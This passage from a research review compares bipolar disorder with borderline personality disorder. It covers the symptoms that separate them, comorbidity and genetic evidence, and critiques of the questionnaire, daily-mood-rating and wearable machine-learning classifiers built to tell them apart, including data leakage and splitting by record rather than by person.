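The manual describes impulsivity as something that comes and goes with mood episodes in bipolar disorder but is a lasting trait in borderline personality disorder. But Sanches points out that people with bipolar disorder also tend to be impulsive between episodes. In studies that Palmer's group cites, borderline patients scored higher on impulsiveness than bipolar II patients, and people with both disorders scored highest.

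Suicide attempts are common in both disorders, though repeated self-injury is a criterion only for borderline personality disorder. Irritability can be the main mood of a manic episode, and difficulty controlling anger is a borderline criterion. A clinician who hears about weeks of arguments and outbursts has to find out whether the person was also sleeping less, talking more and full of energy at the time.

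Palmer and colleagues tested which symptoms distinguish the two disorders in inpatients at a Mayo Clinic mood disorders unit. The 757 patients completed two yes-or-no screening questionnaires, one for each disorder. Psychiatrists' discharge diagnoses served as the reference standard. The psychiatrists diagnosed 130 patients with bipolar disorder and 60 with borderline personality disorder, and 18 patients received both diagnoses. The odds ratios below come from the 172 patients with at least one of the two.

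| Symptom reported | Odds ratio for bipolar | Odds ratio for borderline |
|---|---|---|
| More talkative | 8.59 | 0.26 |
| More energy | 8.36 | 0.23 |
| Elevated mood | 7.10 | 0.31 |
| Less need for sleep | 5.60 | 0.33 |
| Self-harm or suicide attempt | 0.25 | 4.38 |
| Irritability | 0.70* | 2.05* |
| Impulsivity | 0.96* | 1.58* |
| Unstable mood | 1.21* | 1.25* |
| Unstable identity | 0.91* | 1.29* |

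\* Not statistically significant.

An odds ratio of 7.10 means that the odds of a bipolar diagnosis were about seven times as high among patients who reported the symptom as among those who did not. A ratio near 1 means that the symptom did little to distinguish patients by diagnosis. Symptoms of a manic episode and self-harm distinguished them well, but impulsivity and unstable mood, which often bring people to a clinic, did not. However, the sample was small enough to miss moderate differences. The 95% interval for the odds ratio between unstable mood and borderline personality disorder ran from 0.53 to 2.94.

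### Other clues, and why bipolar II is the hard case

Clinicians also ask about the person's sense of self. *Differentiation of bipolar disorder versus borderline personality disorder* (Bayes, Spoelma and colleagues, 2021) reports that people with bipolar disorder tend to have a more coherent sense of self, although they may feel worthless when depressed and grandiose when their mood is elevated. In borderline personality disorder, uncertainty about identity persists whatever the mood. Depression can also feel different, with more emptiness and shame in borderline personality disorder and more self-criticism in bipolar disorder. The Mayo patients' answers to a single question about identity did not separate the groups, so clinicians may need a conversation, not just a checkbox, to assess sense of self.

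Having a parent or sibling with bipolar disorder makes a bipolar diagnosis more likely. In an earlier study by Bayes's group in Sydney, the strongest predictors of borderline personality disorder included childhood sexual abuse, a childhood sense of being detached from oneself, sensitivity to criticism, difficult relationships and having no such relative.

These clues matter most when distinguishing borderline personality disorder from bipolar II. Psychotic symptoms or a hospital stay often make bipolar I easier to recognise. Hypomania involves neither, and Sanches notes that it can be hard to tell from the person's usual state. Hypomania must last at least four days, and borderline moods rarely last more than a few, so a patient who remembers "three or four days" of feeling wonderful last spring could fit either description.

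Applying the four-day rule more strictly may not solve the problem. Sanches describes a study by Bayes and Parker in which dropping the DSM's minimum durations did not seem to change how often borderline patients received a bipolar diagnosis.

### People with both, and people with the wrong one

Some patients are hard to classify because they have both disorders. A meta-analysis of 42 papers, *The prevalence and predictors of bipolar and borderline personality disorders comorbidity* (2016), estimated that 21.6% of people with bipolar disorder also have borderline personality disorder (95% interval 17.0% to 27.1%), and that 18.5% of people with borderline personality disorder also have bipolar disorder. The estimate for people with bipolar II was much higher, at 37.7%, but it came from six studies and was imprecise (95% interval 21.9% to 56.6%). Palmer and colleagues note that the only two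 studies to compare bipolar I and II directly found no significant difference.

Rates of comorbidity vary widely between samples. They were lower in older samples and those with more men, and higher in North American studies than overall. *Factors associated with psychiatric and physical comorbidities in bipolar disorder* (2023), a nationwide study, found borderline personality disorder in only 7.3% of bipolar patients. Some of this variation probably reflects how thoroughly clinicians checked for borderline, since a clinician who has already attributed a patient's mood swings to bipolar disorder may not go through the borderline criteria.

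Other patients have only borderline but have been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. *Borderline personality disorder and the misdiagnosis of bipolar disorder* (Ruggero, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2010) examined this mistake in the 610 Rhode Island outpatients in whom the structured interview had found no bipolar disorder. Of the 52 who met the criteria for borderline, 40% reported a previous bipolar diagnosis (the figure given earlier), compared with about 11% of the other 558.

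Ruggero's group expected the excess bipolar misdiagnoses among borderline patients to come from the criteria that resemble bipolar symptoms, such as unstable mood, anger and impulsivity, but no single criterion stood out as the cause. A clinician therefore could not avoid the mistake by asking more carefully about one symptom. Borderline personality disorder also explains only part of the problem, because roughly three-quarters of the 82 patients with an unconfirmed bipolar diagnosis did not have borderline personality disorder.

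*Revisiting the prevalence of bipolar disorder* (2026), which argues for a broad definition of bipolar disorder, cites the same study as evidence that clinicians overdiagnose borderline personality disorder and miss bipolar disorder. Ruggero and colleagues reported the opposite error, that clinicians overdiagnose bipolar disorder and miss borderline personality disorder.

### Whether they are separate disorders

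Some psychiatrists regard borderline personality disorder as a form of bipolar disorder. According to Sanches's summary, Hagop Akiskal saw it as an irritable, explosive variety of cyclothymia, a long-lasting alternation of mild highs and lows. Others propose that bipolar moods can change within hours, in which case the length of an episode would not distinguish the two disorders. Supporters also cite follow-up studies in which many patients stop meeting the borderline criteria, even though a personality disorder is defined as a lasting pattern. That finding is equally consistent with a bipolar illness that comes and goes and with a separate disorder from which people recover.

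Although some forms of bipolar disorder may look identical to borderline personality disorder, Sanches concludes that the two are distinct. Mood stabilisers, for example, seem to reduce impulsivity in borderline patients without improving their mood much. On temperament questionnaires, the two groups had similar cyclothymic scores, but bipolar patients scored higher for an energetic, confident temperament and lower for depressive, irritable and anxious temperaments.

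de la Rosa, Oquendo and colleagues (2017), in *Determining if Borderline Personality Disorder and Bipolar Disorder Are Alternative Expressions*, approached the question through the way symptoms cluster. They used interviews with 34,653 adults from the general US population, covering nine borderline symptoms, nine of depression and seven of mania. Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying dimensions that would explain which symptoms tend to occur in the same people. If borderline were just another expression of bipolar disorder, its symptoms should have fallen on the same dimensions as mania and depression.

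A model with three dimensions, one each for borderline, depression and mania, fitted best. A standard measure of misfit fell from 0.056 with one dimension to 0.017 with three, and the three-dimension model also fitted well in the half of the sample that the researchers had set aside. Mania and depression correlated at 0.54, borderline and mania at 0.39, and borderline and depression at 0.33. De la Rosa and colleagues interpret these results as two overlapping but different disorders.

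That interpretation depends on the sizes of the correlations, because depression and mania also formed separate dimensions and psychiatrists still treat them as parts of one disorder. No rule sets how far 0.39 must fall below 0.54 for borderline to count as a separate disorder. The interviewers had also told people to leave out borderline symptoms that occurred only while they were depressed or manic, which would tend to make the dimensions more distinct. Bayes and colleagues call the study a latent class analysis, which sorts people into groups, but it was a factor analysis, which sorts symptoms. It therefore cannot show whether patients fall into two natural groups or are spread along a range.

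Borderline personality disorder overlaps genetically with several psychiatric conditions, and studies have not shown that bipolar disorder is the closest. Witt, Streit and colleagues (2017), in *Genome-wide association study of borderline personality disorder reveals genetic overlap*, found an overlap with bipolar disorder, major depression and schizophrenia. A much larger study, *Genome-wide association analyses of borderline personality disorder identify 11 loci* (2026), compared 12,339 people with borderline personality disorder to more than a million without it, all of European ancestry. The strongest genetic correlations were with post-traumatic stress disorder, depression, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, antisocial behaviour, and suicide and self-harm, and bipolar disorder was not among them.

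According to Sanches, bipolar disorder is about as common in the close relatives of borderline patients as in the general population, but *Revisiting the prevalence of bipolar disorder* reports that it is more common in relatives.

The boundaries are also arguably partly conventional. A committee chose where the manual's thresholds, such as four days of hypomania or five of nine borderline criteria, divide ranges of severity. *Borderline personality disorder and other psychiatric, somatic, and behavioral conditions* (2026) studied more than 765,000 pairs of full siblings, as well as half-siblings, and estimated genetic correlations of 0.48 to 1.00 between borderline personality disorder and most of the psychiatric conditions it covered. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same genetic influences affect both conditions. Bipolar disorder also varies genetically within itself. *Evidence for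 genetic heterogeneity between clinical subtypes of bipolar disorder* (2017) found a genetic correlation of 0.78 between types I and II, compared with 0.97 between groups of patients that each contained both types.

On balance, this evidence counts against treating borderline personality disorder as simply a kind of bipolar disorder. It does not establish a clear boundary between the two, because many psychiatric disorders share genetic risk. *Understanding the development of bipolar disorder and borderline personality disorder* (2022), a review of earlier reviews, found factors specific to the development of each disorder and called for studies that follow young people at risk of either.

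### The Sydney questionnaire studies

In 2021 Bayes and colleagues trained a classifier on 82 people with bipolar disorder, 78 of them type II, and 52 with borderline personality disorder. They left out people who had both. They recruited participants mainly from hospitals and clinics, and some through advertisements. The labels were DSM diagnoses from structured interviews. The features came from questionnaires about participants' personality, ways of handling emotion and their parents' behaviour, along with age, gender and personal history.

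The method, a prediction rule ensemble, builds a set of if-then rules and gives each one a weight. One rule applied to people under 51 who were unsure of their identity, seldom put bad events into perspective and made at least some plans for dealing with them. A high score points to borderline personality disorder. Someone to whom no rule applied would score 0.24, and someone to whom only this rule applied would score 0.45.

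The researchers tested the method with ten rounds of tenfold cross-validation. It agreed with the DSM diagnosis for 99 of 134 participants (73.9%), including 84.1% of those with bipolar disorder and 57.7% of those with borderline personality disorder. Answering "bipolar" every time would have been right for 82 participants (61.2%), 17 fewer. A second version, which reduced most of the questionnaire answers to yes or no, was right for 87.8% of those with bipolar disorder and 50% of those with borderline personality disorder. *Machine learning approaches to distinguish bipolar disorder from borderline personality disorder* (Dargél, Tanya and colleagues, 2026) quotes 87.8% and 57.7% side by side, but the two figures come from different versions.

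Bayes and colleagues describe the borderline result as only marginally above chance, which is too harsh. The classifier labeled 43 of the 134 people as borderline. Assigning 43 borderline labels at random would have identified about 32% of the 52 borderline patients, whereas the classifier identified 57.7% and missed 22.

Bayes, Spoelma and Parker (2022), in *Comorbid bipolar disorder and borderline personality disorder*, added 53 people with both diagnoses. Dargél and colleagues report that the model separated them from people with bipolar disorder alone with 79.6% accuracy, and from people with borderline personality disorder alone with 61.7% accuracy. Always choosing the larger group would have scored 60.7% and 50.5%, respectively. On these measures, people with both disorders were much more like those with borderline personality disorder alone than those with bipolar disorder alone.

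The choice of questions may explain this. A classifier needs signs of past hypomania to separate borderline alone from borderline with bipolar disorder. None of the rules from the 2021 study includes elevated mood, extra energy or less need for sleep, the symptoms that best separated the Mayo patients.

### Two faults in the test

The personality questionnaire had 113 items, too many for a sample of 134 people. Bayes and colleagues compared the two groups' answers, kept the ten items that differed most, and then built and cross-validated the classifier. They appear to have chosen the ten items using the whole sample. If so, the people in each test set had already influenced which items were chosen, which is a form of data leakage.

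If none of the 113 items distinguished the two disorders, and every patient had a 50% chance of answering yes to each, five or six items would still show a gap of 17 percentage points or more between groups of 82 and 52 by chance. Choosing the ten items with the largest gaps would select these items, and cross-validation would make them look informative because the gaps were calculated partly from the test patients' answers. Choosing the ten items again in each round, using only the training patients, prevents this leakage. The Sydney items probably carry real information, so the leakage may have raised the score only slightly, but it is impossible to tell from the published figures by how much.

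The second fault is criterion contamination, which occurs when the inputs restate the criteria used to assign the label. Several of the selected items closely resemble the DSM's borderline criteria:

| Questionnaire item, paraphrased | Borderline criterion |
|---|---|
| I don't know who I am | Unstable sense of self |
| I have felt empty for as long as I can remember | Persistent emptiness |
| I idealise people, then try to hurt them if they hurt me | Intense, unstable relationships |
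| I have suicidal thoughts after a break-up or rejection | Suicidal behaviour, fear of abandonment |
| Under stress, I feel that others are deliberately mean | Paranoid thoughts under stress |

An interviewer asked participants about identity to decide whether they had borderline personality disorder, and the classifier then predicted that decision from each participant's written answer about identity. Its success mainly shows that people give similar answers in writing and in person. The classifier could be useful as an inexpensive substitute for part of the interview, but its success is not independent evidence for the diagnosis. The Mayo questionnaires have the same problem, because they cover talkativeness and reduced sleep, which are criteria for mania.

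The classifier also uses gender, and several of its rules raise the borderline score only for women. About 85% of the participants with borderline personality disorder were women, compared with 54% of those with bipolar disorder. If clinicians diagnose borderline personality disorder more readily in women, the classifier will reproduce that bias and miss more men with the disorder.

Another problem is that the printed rules probably swap the codes for yes and no. Bayes and colleagues write that childhood sexual abuse is more common in borderline personality disorder, yet in their tables a "yes" to it lowers the borderline score. A "yes" to a family history of bipolar disorder raises the score, which is also backwards. The swap would not affect the reported accuracy, but it would mislead anyone who turned the tables into the simple app that the paper suggests.

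### The patients left out

Four of the five studies in Dargél and colleagues' review, including the Oxford study of daily mood ratings, excluded people with both disorders. The 2021 Sydney study also excluded people with psychotic features or current substance dependence, and everyone in it had a previous diagnosis of at least one of the two disorders. Selecting clear-cut groups makes it easier to see how the disorders differ, but it also makes classification easier than it would be in a clinic. For example, a classifier that is right about 90% of clear cases and 55% of doubtful ones would be 90% accurate in a study that admits only clear cases, but 76% accurate in a clinic where four patients in ten are doubtful cases.

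A classifier with only two possible answers cannot be fully right about someone who has both disorders. If the 2021 classifier had been applied to all 187 people from the two Sydney studies, its 99 correct answers would have been 53% of the total. The researchers had sought out people with both diagnoses, so an ordinary clinic would probably see fewer of them. On the Mayo unit, 18 of the 172 patients with one or both disorders had both.

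Of the 757 Mayo patients, 585 had neither bipolar disorder nor borderline personality disorder. Most patients on the unit had depression without bipolar disorder. A two-way classifier would have assigned all 585 to one of the two disorders.

When a single classifier chooses between bipolar disorder and borderline personality disorder, signs of borderline raise its score and signs of bipolar disorder lower it. A person with strong signs of both can therefore score near 0.5, and so can a person with no clear signs of either. The score doesn't distinguish these two patients, though the first may need treatment for both disorders and the second for something else. Two separate classifiers, one for each disorder, could tell them apart, but researchers would need to train them on the comorbid and doubtful cases that most studies have left out.

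## Classifying people from daily mood ratings and movement

In the Sydney questionnaires, people described themselves once, from memory. Daily ratings record moods close to when they occur, so the ratings should show how long moods last and how sharply they change. Clinicians use both to tell the two disorders apart. Researchers at the University of Oxford collected daily ratings in AMoSS (Automated Monitoring of Symptom Severity), a study of people with bipolar disorder, people with borderline personality disorder and healthy volunteers.

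### The Oxford cohort

For *Daily longitudinal self-monitoring of mood variability in bipolar disorder and borderline personality disorder*, Tsanas, Saunders and colleagues (2016) recruited 139 people and analysed the 130 who provided at least two months of data: 48 with bipolar disorder, 31 with borderline personality disorder and 51 healthy volunteers. One psychiatrist confirmed the patients' diagnoses using the SCID and the borderline questions from the IPDE, so the labels depend on a single clinician's judgement.

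Every evening a phone app prompted participants to rate how anxious, elated, sad, angry, irritable and energetic they felt, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). Once a week they filled in questionnaires on mania, depression, anxiety and quality of life. They signed up for three months and could stay longer, and 61 took part for at least a year. Some also gave interviews, which researchers later used to build speech-based classifiers.

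The groups differed clearly before anyone trained a classifier:

| Median for each group | Bipolar | Borderline | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression score (0 to 27) | 6.25 | 14.5 | 1 |
| Anxiety score (0 to 21) | 5 | 12 | 0 |
| Mania score (0 to 20) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Typical change in negative mood between daily ratings | 1.77 | 2.37 | 0.86 |

People in the borderline group were more depressed and anxious than those in the bipolar group, and their moods changed more from day to day. Mania scores did not separate the two disorders. Tsanas and colleagues found that daily ratings showed the difference in variability much better than weekly questionnaires did.

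### From ratings to a path signature

Averages and measures of variability ignore the order of mood ratings. *A signature-based machine learning model for distinguishing bipolar disorder and borderline personality disorder* (Perez Arribas, Goodwin and colleagues, 2018) used a method that takes this order into account. The researchers split each participant's ratings into runs of 20 consecutive ratings and trained a classifier to assign each run to one of the three groups. A run can cover three weeks or considerably more, because the ratings need not come from consecutive days.

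The researchers treated each run of ratings as a path with seven dimensions, one for time and one for each of six moods. For each mood, they kept a running total of how far the ratings were above or below 4, the middle of the scale, so the total rises when a rating is above 4 and falls when it is below.

A path signature is a list of numbers that summarises such a path. Wu, Goodwin and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying psychiatric diagnosis from missing mood data*, define it as the collection of all the path's iterated integrals, which are integrals taken one inside another. The first-level terms give the total movement in each dimension:

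S(i) = ∫ dXᵢ = Xᵢ(end) − Xᵢ(start)

Because the path adds up ratings, this term is simply a multiple of the average rating, measured from the midpoint. The second-level terms take two dimensions at a time:

S(i, j) = ∫∫ dXᵢ(s) dXⱼ(t), over all times s < t

The condition s < t makes the term depend on the order in which i and j change. The term is the sum, along the path, of each small rise in j multiplied by how far i has already risen. Third-level terms combine three dimensions in the same way, and the levels continue without limit.

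Suppose a participant is anxious for the first ten ratings of a run and angry for the last ten, and each mood otherwise stays at the midpoint. After rescaling, the anxiety line rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the run, and the anger line does the same in the second half. Anger rises only when anxiety is already at 1, so S(anxiety, anger) is 1 × 1 = 1. Anxiety rises only while anger is still at 0, so S(anger, anxiety) is 0. If anger comes first, the two values swap.

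| Term | Anxiety, then anger | Anger, then anxiety | Both mildly raised throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| S(anxiety) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S(anger) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S(anxiety, anger) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| S(anger, anxiety) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Average anxiety and average anger are the same in all three columns, so a classifier that uses only averages cannot tell these people apart. Terms that pair a mood with time work the same way and show whether the mood was high early or late in the run.

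With seven dimensions, the signature has 7 first-level terms and 7 × 7 = 49 second-level terms. By convention it also begins with the constant 1, so stopping at level two gives 1 + 7 + 49 = 57 features. By comparison, a run contains 20 × 7 = 140 raw numbers, and a list of those numbers, their squares and the products of every pair would have more than 10,000 entries.

Higher levels add detail but also many more features, with 400 at level three and 2,801 at level four. Accuracy fell from 75% at level two to 70% at level three and 69% at level four, probably because the classifier had too few runs to learn from so many features.

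### The 2018 results

Perez Arribas and colleagues passed the features to a random forest, a set of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data and the features. Each tree predicts a group, and the most common prediction is the forest's output.

The forest chose the right group out of three 75% of the time. A forest that used only the average rating for each mood managed 54%. The researchers also trained on two groups at a time:

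| Comparison | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline and healthy | 93% | 0.98 |
| Bipolar and healthy | 84% | 0.91 |
| Bipolar and borderline | 80% | 0.86 |

The last row matters most to clinicians, because they rarely need a program to distinguish patients with borderline personality disorder from healthy volunteers.

The signature itself accounts for seven points of its 21-point lead over the averages. When the researchers replaced its 57 features with 57 randomly chosen combinations of the raw ratings, accuracy was still 68%, so most of the improvement came from giving the forest more detail than six averages.

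The 75% appears to be a share of runs, although Perez Arribas and colleagues describe it as a share of participants. *A signature-based machine learning model for bipolar disorder and borderline personality disorder* (Perez Arribas, Saunders and colleagues, 2017), a preprint of the same work, includes a table of results that add up to 220 runs, 164 of them correct. Half of the 56 errors confused the two disorders with each other, 14 in each direction.

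The researchers also used the signatures to forecast each participant's next rating. Depending on the mood, the forecast was within one point of the actual rating 89% to 98% of the time for healthy volunteers, 82% to 90% for people with bipolar disorder, and 70% to 78% for people with borderline personality disorder. The lower accuracy for the borderline group fits the larger daily changes in their ratings.

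### One person's runs on both sides of the test

In the 2018 paper, the researchers randomly divided 2,192 runs into 1,534 for training and 658 for testing. Because they split the data by run rather than by person, one person's runs could appear in both sets.

The numbers in the paper are inconsistent. Its results section refers to 517 training runs, and its discussion to a data set of 733 examples. The 2017 preprint has 733 runs, 513 for training and 220 for testing, and the same accuracies and AUCs as the 2018 paper, so the published scores probably come from the smaller set. In both versions, the researchers describe dividing the runs at random.

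The 130 people contributed 733 runs, an average of between five and six each. If someone has six runs and one is in the test set, the chance that the other five are too is about 0.3⁵, or one in 400. Almost every test run therefore came from someone who also had runs in the training set, labelled with their diagnosis.

This is a form of data leakage, and it can raise the score because people have habits. One participant might rate her energy at 3 nearly every evening and never use the ends of the scale. If the forest was trained on four of her runs labelled "borderline", it can classify a fifth correctly because that run resembles the other four, even if her habit has nothing to do with borderline personality disorder. This doesn't work for a new patient, who has no runs in the training data.

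Leakage can raise measured accuracy substantially. A hypothetical classifier that matches 40% of test runs to people in the training set, and classifies 60% of the rest correctly, will have a measured accuracy of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 76%, but an accuracy of only 60% on new patients. Nobody has published the real figures for the Oxford classifier. Leakage also favours detailed features over simple ones, since 57 numbers identify a person better than six averages do. This may account for part of the signature's lead over the averages.

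Perez Arribas and colleagues randomly redrew the training runs 100 times to check whether the result was stable, and accuracy varied by only about two points. The redrawn runs came from the same people, so the check does not indicate how well the classifier would work on other people.

### The dispute over how to split

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) had warned against this kind of test a year earlier in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*. They call it record-wise splitting. The alternative, subject-wise (or person-wise) splitting, keeps all of one person's data on the same side of the split.

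In one example, four people each walk at a constant speed. Two are healthy and walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Walking speed is a poor guide to diagnosis here, and a classifier tested on a person who was not in its training data is right about half the time. If each person contributes ten records and the researchers split the records at random between training and testing, accuracy rises to 100%, because the classifier can recognise each person by their exact speed. A speed of 0.4, for instance, always belongs to the slower healthy person.

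The same thing happened with real data when the researchers trained random forests to tell from a phone's motion sensors whether people were sitting, walking or climbing stairs. With two people, the error was 2% with a record-wise split and 27% with a person-wise split. With 30 people, the person-wise error was still about 7%. In simulations, the gap narrowed as the number of people grew, because individuals became harder to identify. The inflation in a study of 130 people may therefore be smaller than these examples suggest.

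Saeb and colleagues also reviewed 62 studies that used phones or wearable sensors for clinical predictions, and found record-wise splitting in 28 of them. The median error was 5.6% in the record-wise studies and 13% in the others, although the two sets also differed in what they tried to predict.

*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) presents the views of two reviewers of that paper and its authors' response. Max Little, one of the reviewers, objected that person-wise splitting is not always valid. If people differ greatly from one another, leaving a person out also removes part of the pattern the classifier needs to learn. The training and test data then come from different distributions, and the score may be too low. He argued that the underlying problem is confounding, in which the classifier uses something that merely accompanies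 the diagnosis, and that researchers should find and remove the confounding. For example, if all the healthy volunteers in a study are younger than the patients, a classifier can succeed by detecting age, even when the data are split by person.

Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, argued that the choice of test should depend on the program's purpose. A program meant to diagnose new patients should be tested on new people, while one meant to predict a known patient's future should be tested on that patient's later data. Saeb's group replied that a record-wise split would let a program appear to diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses.

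Saeb and Varoquaux have the better argument when the program is meant to diagnose. A clinic faces the mismatch that Little describes whenever a new patient arrives, so a fair test should include it. Person-wise splitting has since become common advice, for example in the tutorial *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation* (2023). Little is also right about age, and that point applies to the Oxford cohort, whose groups differed in much more than their diagnoses.

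De Azevedo Cardoso and colleagues describe a classifier that used daily self-ratings and phone use to distinguish bipolar disorder from depression without mania, with an AUC of 0.84. Under leave-one-out testing, the AUC fell to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, apparently because the patterns in the phone data were highly individual.

In one analysis, Perez Arribas and colleagues at Oxford trained the classifier on everyone except one person, classified that person's runs, and repeated this for each of the 121 participants with at least five runs. They plotted each person as a point in a triangle whose corners stood for the three groups. Someone with half of their runs classified as bipolar and half as borderline would lie midway between those two corners. In each group, the points were densest near the correct corner, most consistently among the healthy volunteers. This is good evidence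 that the ratings help distinguish the groups even in people the classifier was not trained on. But they published the result only as a plot, without an accuracy figure, so it cannot replace the 75%.

### The 2022 reanalysis

Wu and colleagues returned to the cohort in 2022 and split the data by person. Instead of the daily ratings, they used weekly questionnaires from 139 people: 53 with bipolar disorder, 34 with borderline personality disorder and 52 healthy volunteers. They cut each person's scores into ten-week windows, 6,690 in total, and summarised each window by its log-signature, a shorter form of the signature that leaves out redundant terms. In the table above, for example, S(anxiety, anger) and S(anger, anxiety) always add up to S(anxiety) × S(anger), so one of them can be calculated from the other three terms.

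The researchers tested a random forest by threefold cross-validation. Each person's windows then voted on that person's diagnosis.

| Method | People classified correctly, of 139 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Log-signature with missed responses | 104 | 74.8% |
| Best method of filling in missed responses | 98 | 70.5% |
| Average scores | 89 | 64.0% |

Classifying everyone as bipolar would have been correct for 53 of the 139 people (38%), so even the average scores are quite informative. The result has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way.

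The log-signature method classified six more people correctly than the best filling-in method. If it was right about six people the other method got wrong, and the reverse never happened, a split that uneven would arise by chance about 3% of the time. For a split of seven to one, the chance would be 7%. Wu and colleagues do not report the actual split. When they combined the windows' probabilities instead of counting votes, the lead shrank to four people.

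The 75% from 2018 was calculated over runs of daily ratings, while the 74.8% from 2022 was calculated over people, each judged on all their weekly questionnaires, so the later figure does not confirm the earlier one. The change of data and voting also helped the simple method, which rose from 54% to 64% despite the stricter test. The 2022 result therefore does not show how much leakage inflated the 2018 score. It is the better estimate of how well the approach works on new people from the same cohort, though neither group of researchers tested a finished classifier elsewhere.

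The bipolar group was the hardest to identify. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged people who have the condition, was 0.66 for bipolar disorder, 0.75 for borderline and 0.83 for healthy volunteers. According to Wu and colleagues, some bipolar participants had long stable periods and resembled the healthy group, while others were depressed and unstable throughout and resembled the borderline group.

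### Missed responses as a signal

About 90% of the participants missed at least one weekly response. Researchers usually drop such weeks or fill them in with an estimate. Wu and colleagues instead added a running count of missed responses to the path, and repeated the last valid score to keep the other dimensions complete:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression score as reported | 8 | missed | missed | 12 |
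| Depression score in the path | 8 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Missed responses so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The signature can then capture, for example, that someone tends to stop answering after their anxiety rises. Healthy volunteers missed the fewest questionnaires and people with borderline personality disorder the most, so the number missed itself helps to separate the groups.

Wu and colleagues' comparison does not establish their conclusion that missing data carries valuable clinical information, though the conclusion is plausible because a person in crisis may well ignore a questionnaire. The winning method used both log-signatures and a count of missing responses, while the filling-in methods passed raw scores to the forest. The study did not test log-signatures without the count, so it cannot separate the effects of the two. The researchers singled out two people as correctly classified only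 by the winning method, and one of them had not missed a single week.

The gaps may also reflect the burden of a long study. Tsanas and colleagues found that after three months, the period participants had originally agreed to, the median response rate for the weekly questionnaires was 100% in the borderline group and 92% in the bipolar group. After a year, the rates were 66% and 86%, respectively. If missed responses were a direct sign of borderline personality disorder, they would probably appear from the start. Most of the bipolar participants had also come from an earlier, larger study, which the researchers suspected made them more reliable than newcomers. A clinic that sent different reminders, or asked for only a month of data, could see quite different gaps.

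### Other differences between the groups

The forest's four most important features were the total changes in the depression, anxiety, quality-of-life and mania scores, in that order, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge are equivalent to averages. Depression had an importance of 0.151, mania 0.051 and the count of missed responses 0.013. The classifier relied mostly on how unwell people felt, and the borderline group's median depression score was more than twice the bipolar group's.

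Current symptom severity is a poor basis for choosing between these diagnoses. People with bipolar disorder are depressed for much of their illness, and one who comes to a clinic during a depressive episode could score 15 for depression, like the typical borderline participant. The Oxford participants were outpatients, and Perez Arribas and colleagues note that the sample left out people who were acutely unwell. The median mania score was 1 in both groups, so the classifiers had little data on mania, the symptom that defines bipolar disorder. A stricter test would compare bipolar and borderline patients who are equally depressed.

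Sex and medication differed too, as Tsanas and colleagues recorded at the start of the study:

| | Bipolar (48 people) | Borderline (31 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 16 | 2 |
| Taking lithium | 19 | 0 |
| Taking an anticonvulsant | 19 | 1 |
| Taking an antipsychotic | 33 | 6 |
| Taking an antidepressant | 17 | 23 |

A rule that called everyone on an antipsychotic bipolar and everyone else borderline would be right for 33 + 25 = 58 of these 79 people, or 73%. The mood classifier reached 80% on the same two groups, in a test that probably overstated its accuracy. The classifier was not given people's medications, but drugs that sedate people or steady their moods can affect the ratings. Because doctors prescribe according to the diagnosis, a classifier that detects these effects is partly using an earlier doctor's decision, and it would have less information about an untreated patient. Researchers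 did not record changes in medication during the study, so they cannot easily separate the effects of the drugs from those of the disorders.

The cohort excluded people who had both diagnoses, psychosis, or another significant condition, so it leans towards clear-cut cases, as the Sydney sample did.

### Movement and sleep

Movement sensors avoid some of the problems with self-ratings because they need no answers from the patient. *Circadian rest-activity patterns in bipolar disorder and borderline personality disorder* (McGowan, Goodwin and colleagues, 2019) analysed 28 days of wrist movement from 31 AMoSS participants with bipolar disorder, 21 with borderline personality disorder and 35 healthy volunteers. The groups differed in the timing of their activity, but not significantly in how much they moved or how regular their days were. The quietest five hours of the night began at 02:13 on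 average in the borderline group, 00:38 in the bipolar group and 00:26 in the healthy group. After adjustment for sex, body mass index and employment, this period still began 1 hour 38 minutes later in the borderline group than in the bipolar group.

Start times within each group had a standard deviation of about 80 minutes, so the two groups overlap considerably. If the times follow a bell curve, a cut-off halfway between the two averages would misclassify more than a quarter of people. The AUC would be about 0.80, not far below the 0.86 from the mood signatures. This figure is calculated from group averages, and nobody has tested it on new people.

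Late nights also have other explanations. In the borderline group, 52% were unemployed, compared with 7% of the bipolar group, and people without a job have less reason to get up early. The researchers adjusted for this, but the adjustment relied on little data because only two people in the bipolar group were unemployed. They also note that unstable moods and a chaotic routine could delay sleep, for instance by changing when people get daylight.

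Carr, Saunders and colleagues (2018) found less with shorter recordings in *Variability in phase and amplitude of diurnal rhythms*. They tried to record movement, posture and heart rate with a chest patch in 113 AMoSS participants, and obtained four usable days from 54. The groups did not differ significantly in the variability of these daily rhythms after correction for the number of comparisons. Over the same four days, mood ratings made up to ten times a day clearly separated the borderline group from the bipolar group. The study had only 14 borderline participants, so it could easily have missed a real difference in movement, but its results suggest that the mood ratings were more informative.

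Movement may be more useful for tracking symptoms within a disorder than for telling the disorders apart. *Actigraphic patterns, impulsivity and mood instability* (McGowan et al., 2020) found that borderline participants with less regular days tended to be more impulsive, with a correlation of −0.66 between regularity and impulsivity. This helps describe patients who already have the diagnosis, but impulsivity is also common in bipolar disorder.

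### Wearables since 2025

Most recent work with wearables instead aims to detect or predict mood episodes in people already known to have bipolar disorder. *Using Wearable Device and Machine Learning to Predict Mood Symptoms in Bipolar Disorder* (Wu, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) followed 24 such people, and *Passive Monitoring for Detecting Hypomanic Symptoms in Bipolar Disorder* (Halabi, Alda and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of hypomania. *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* (Kutcher, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 studies that used sensors or phone records, only nine of which compared diagnostic groups.

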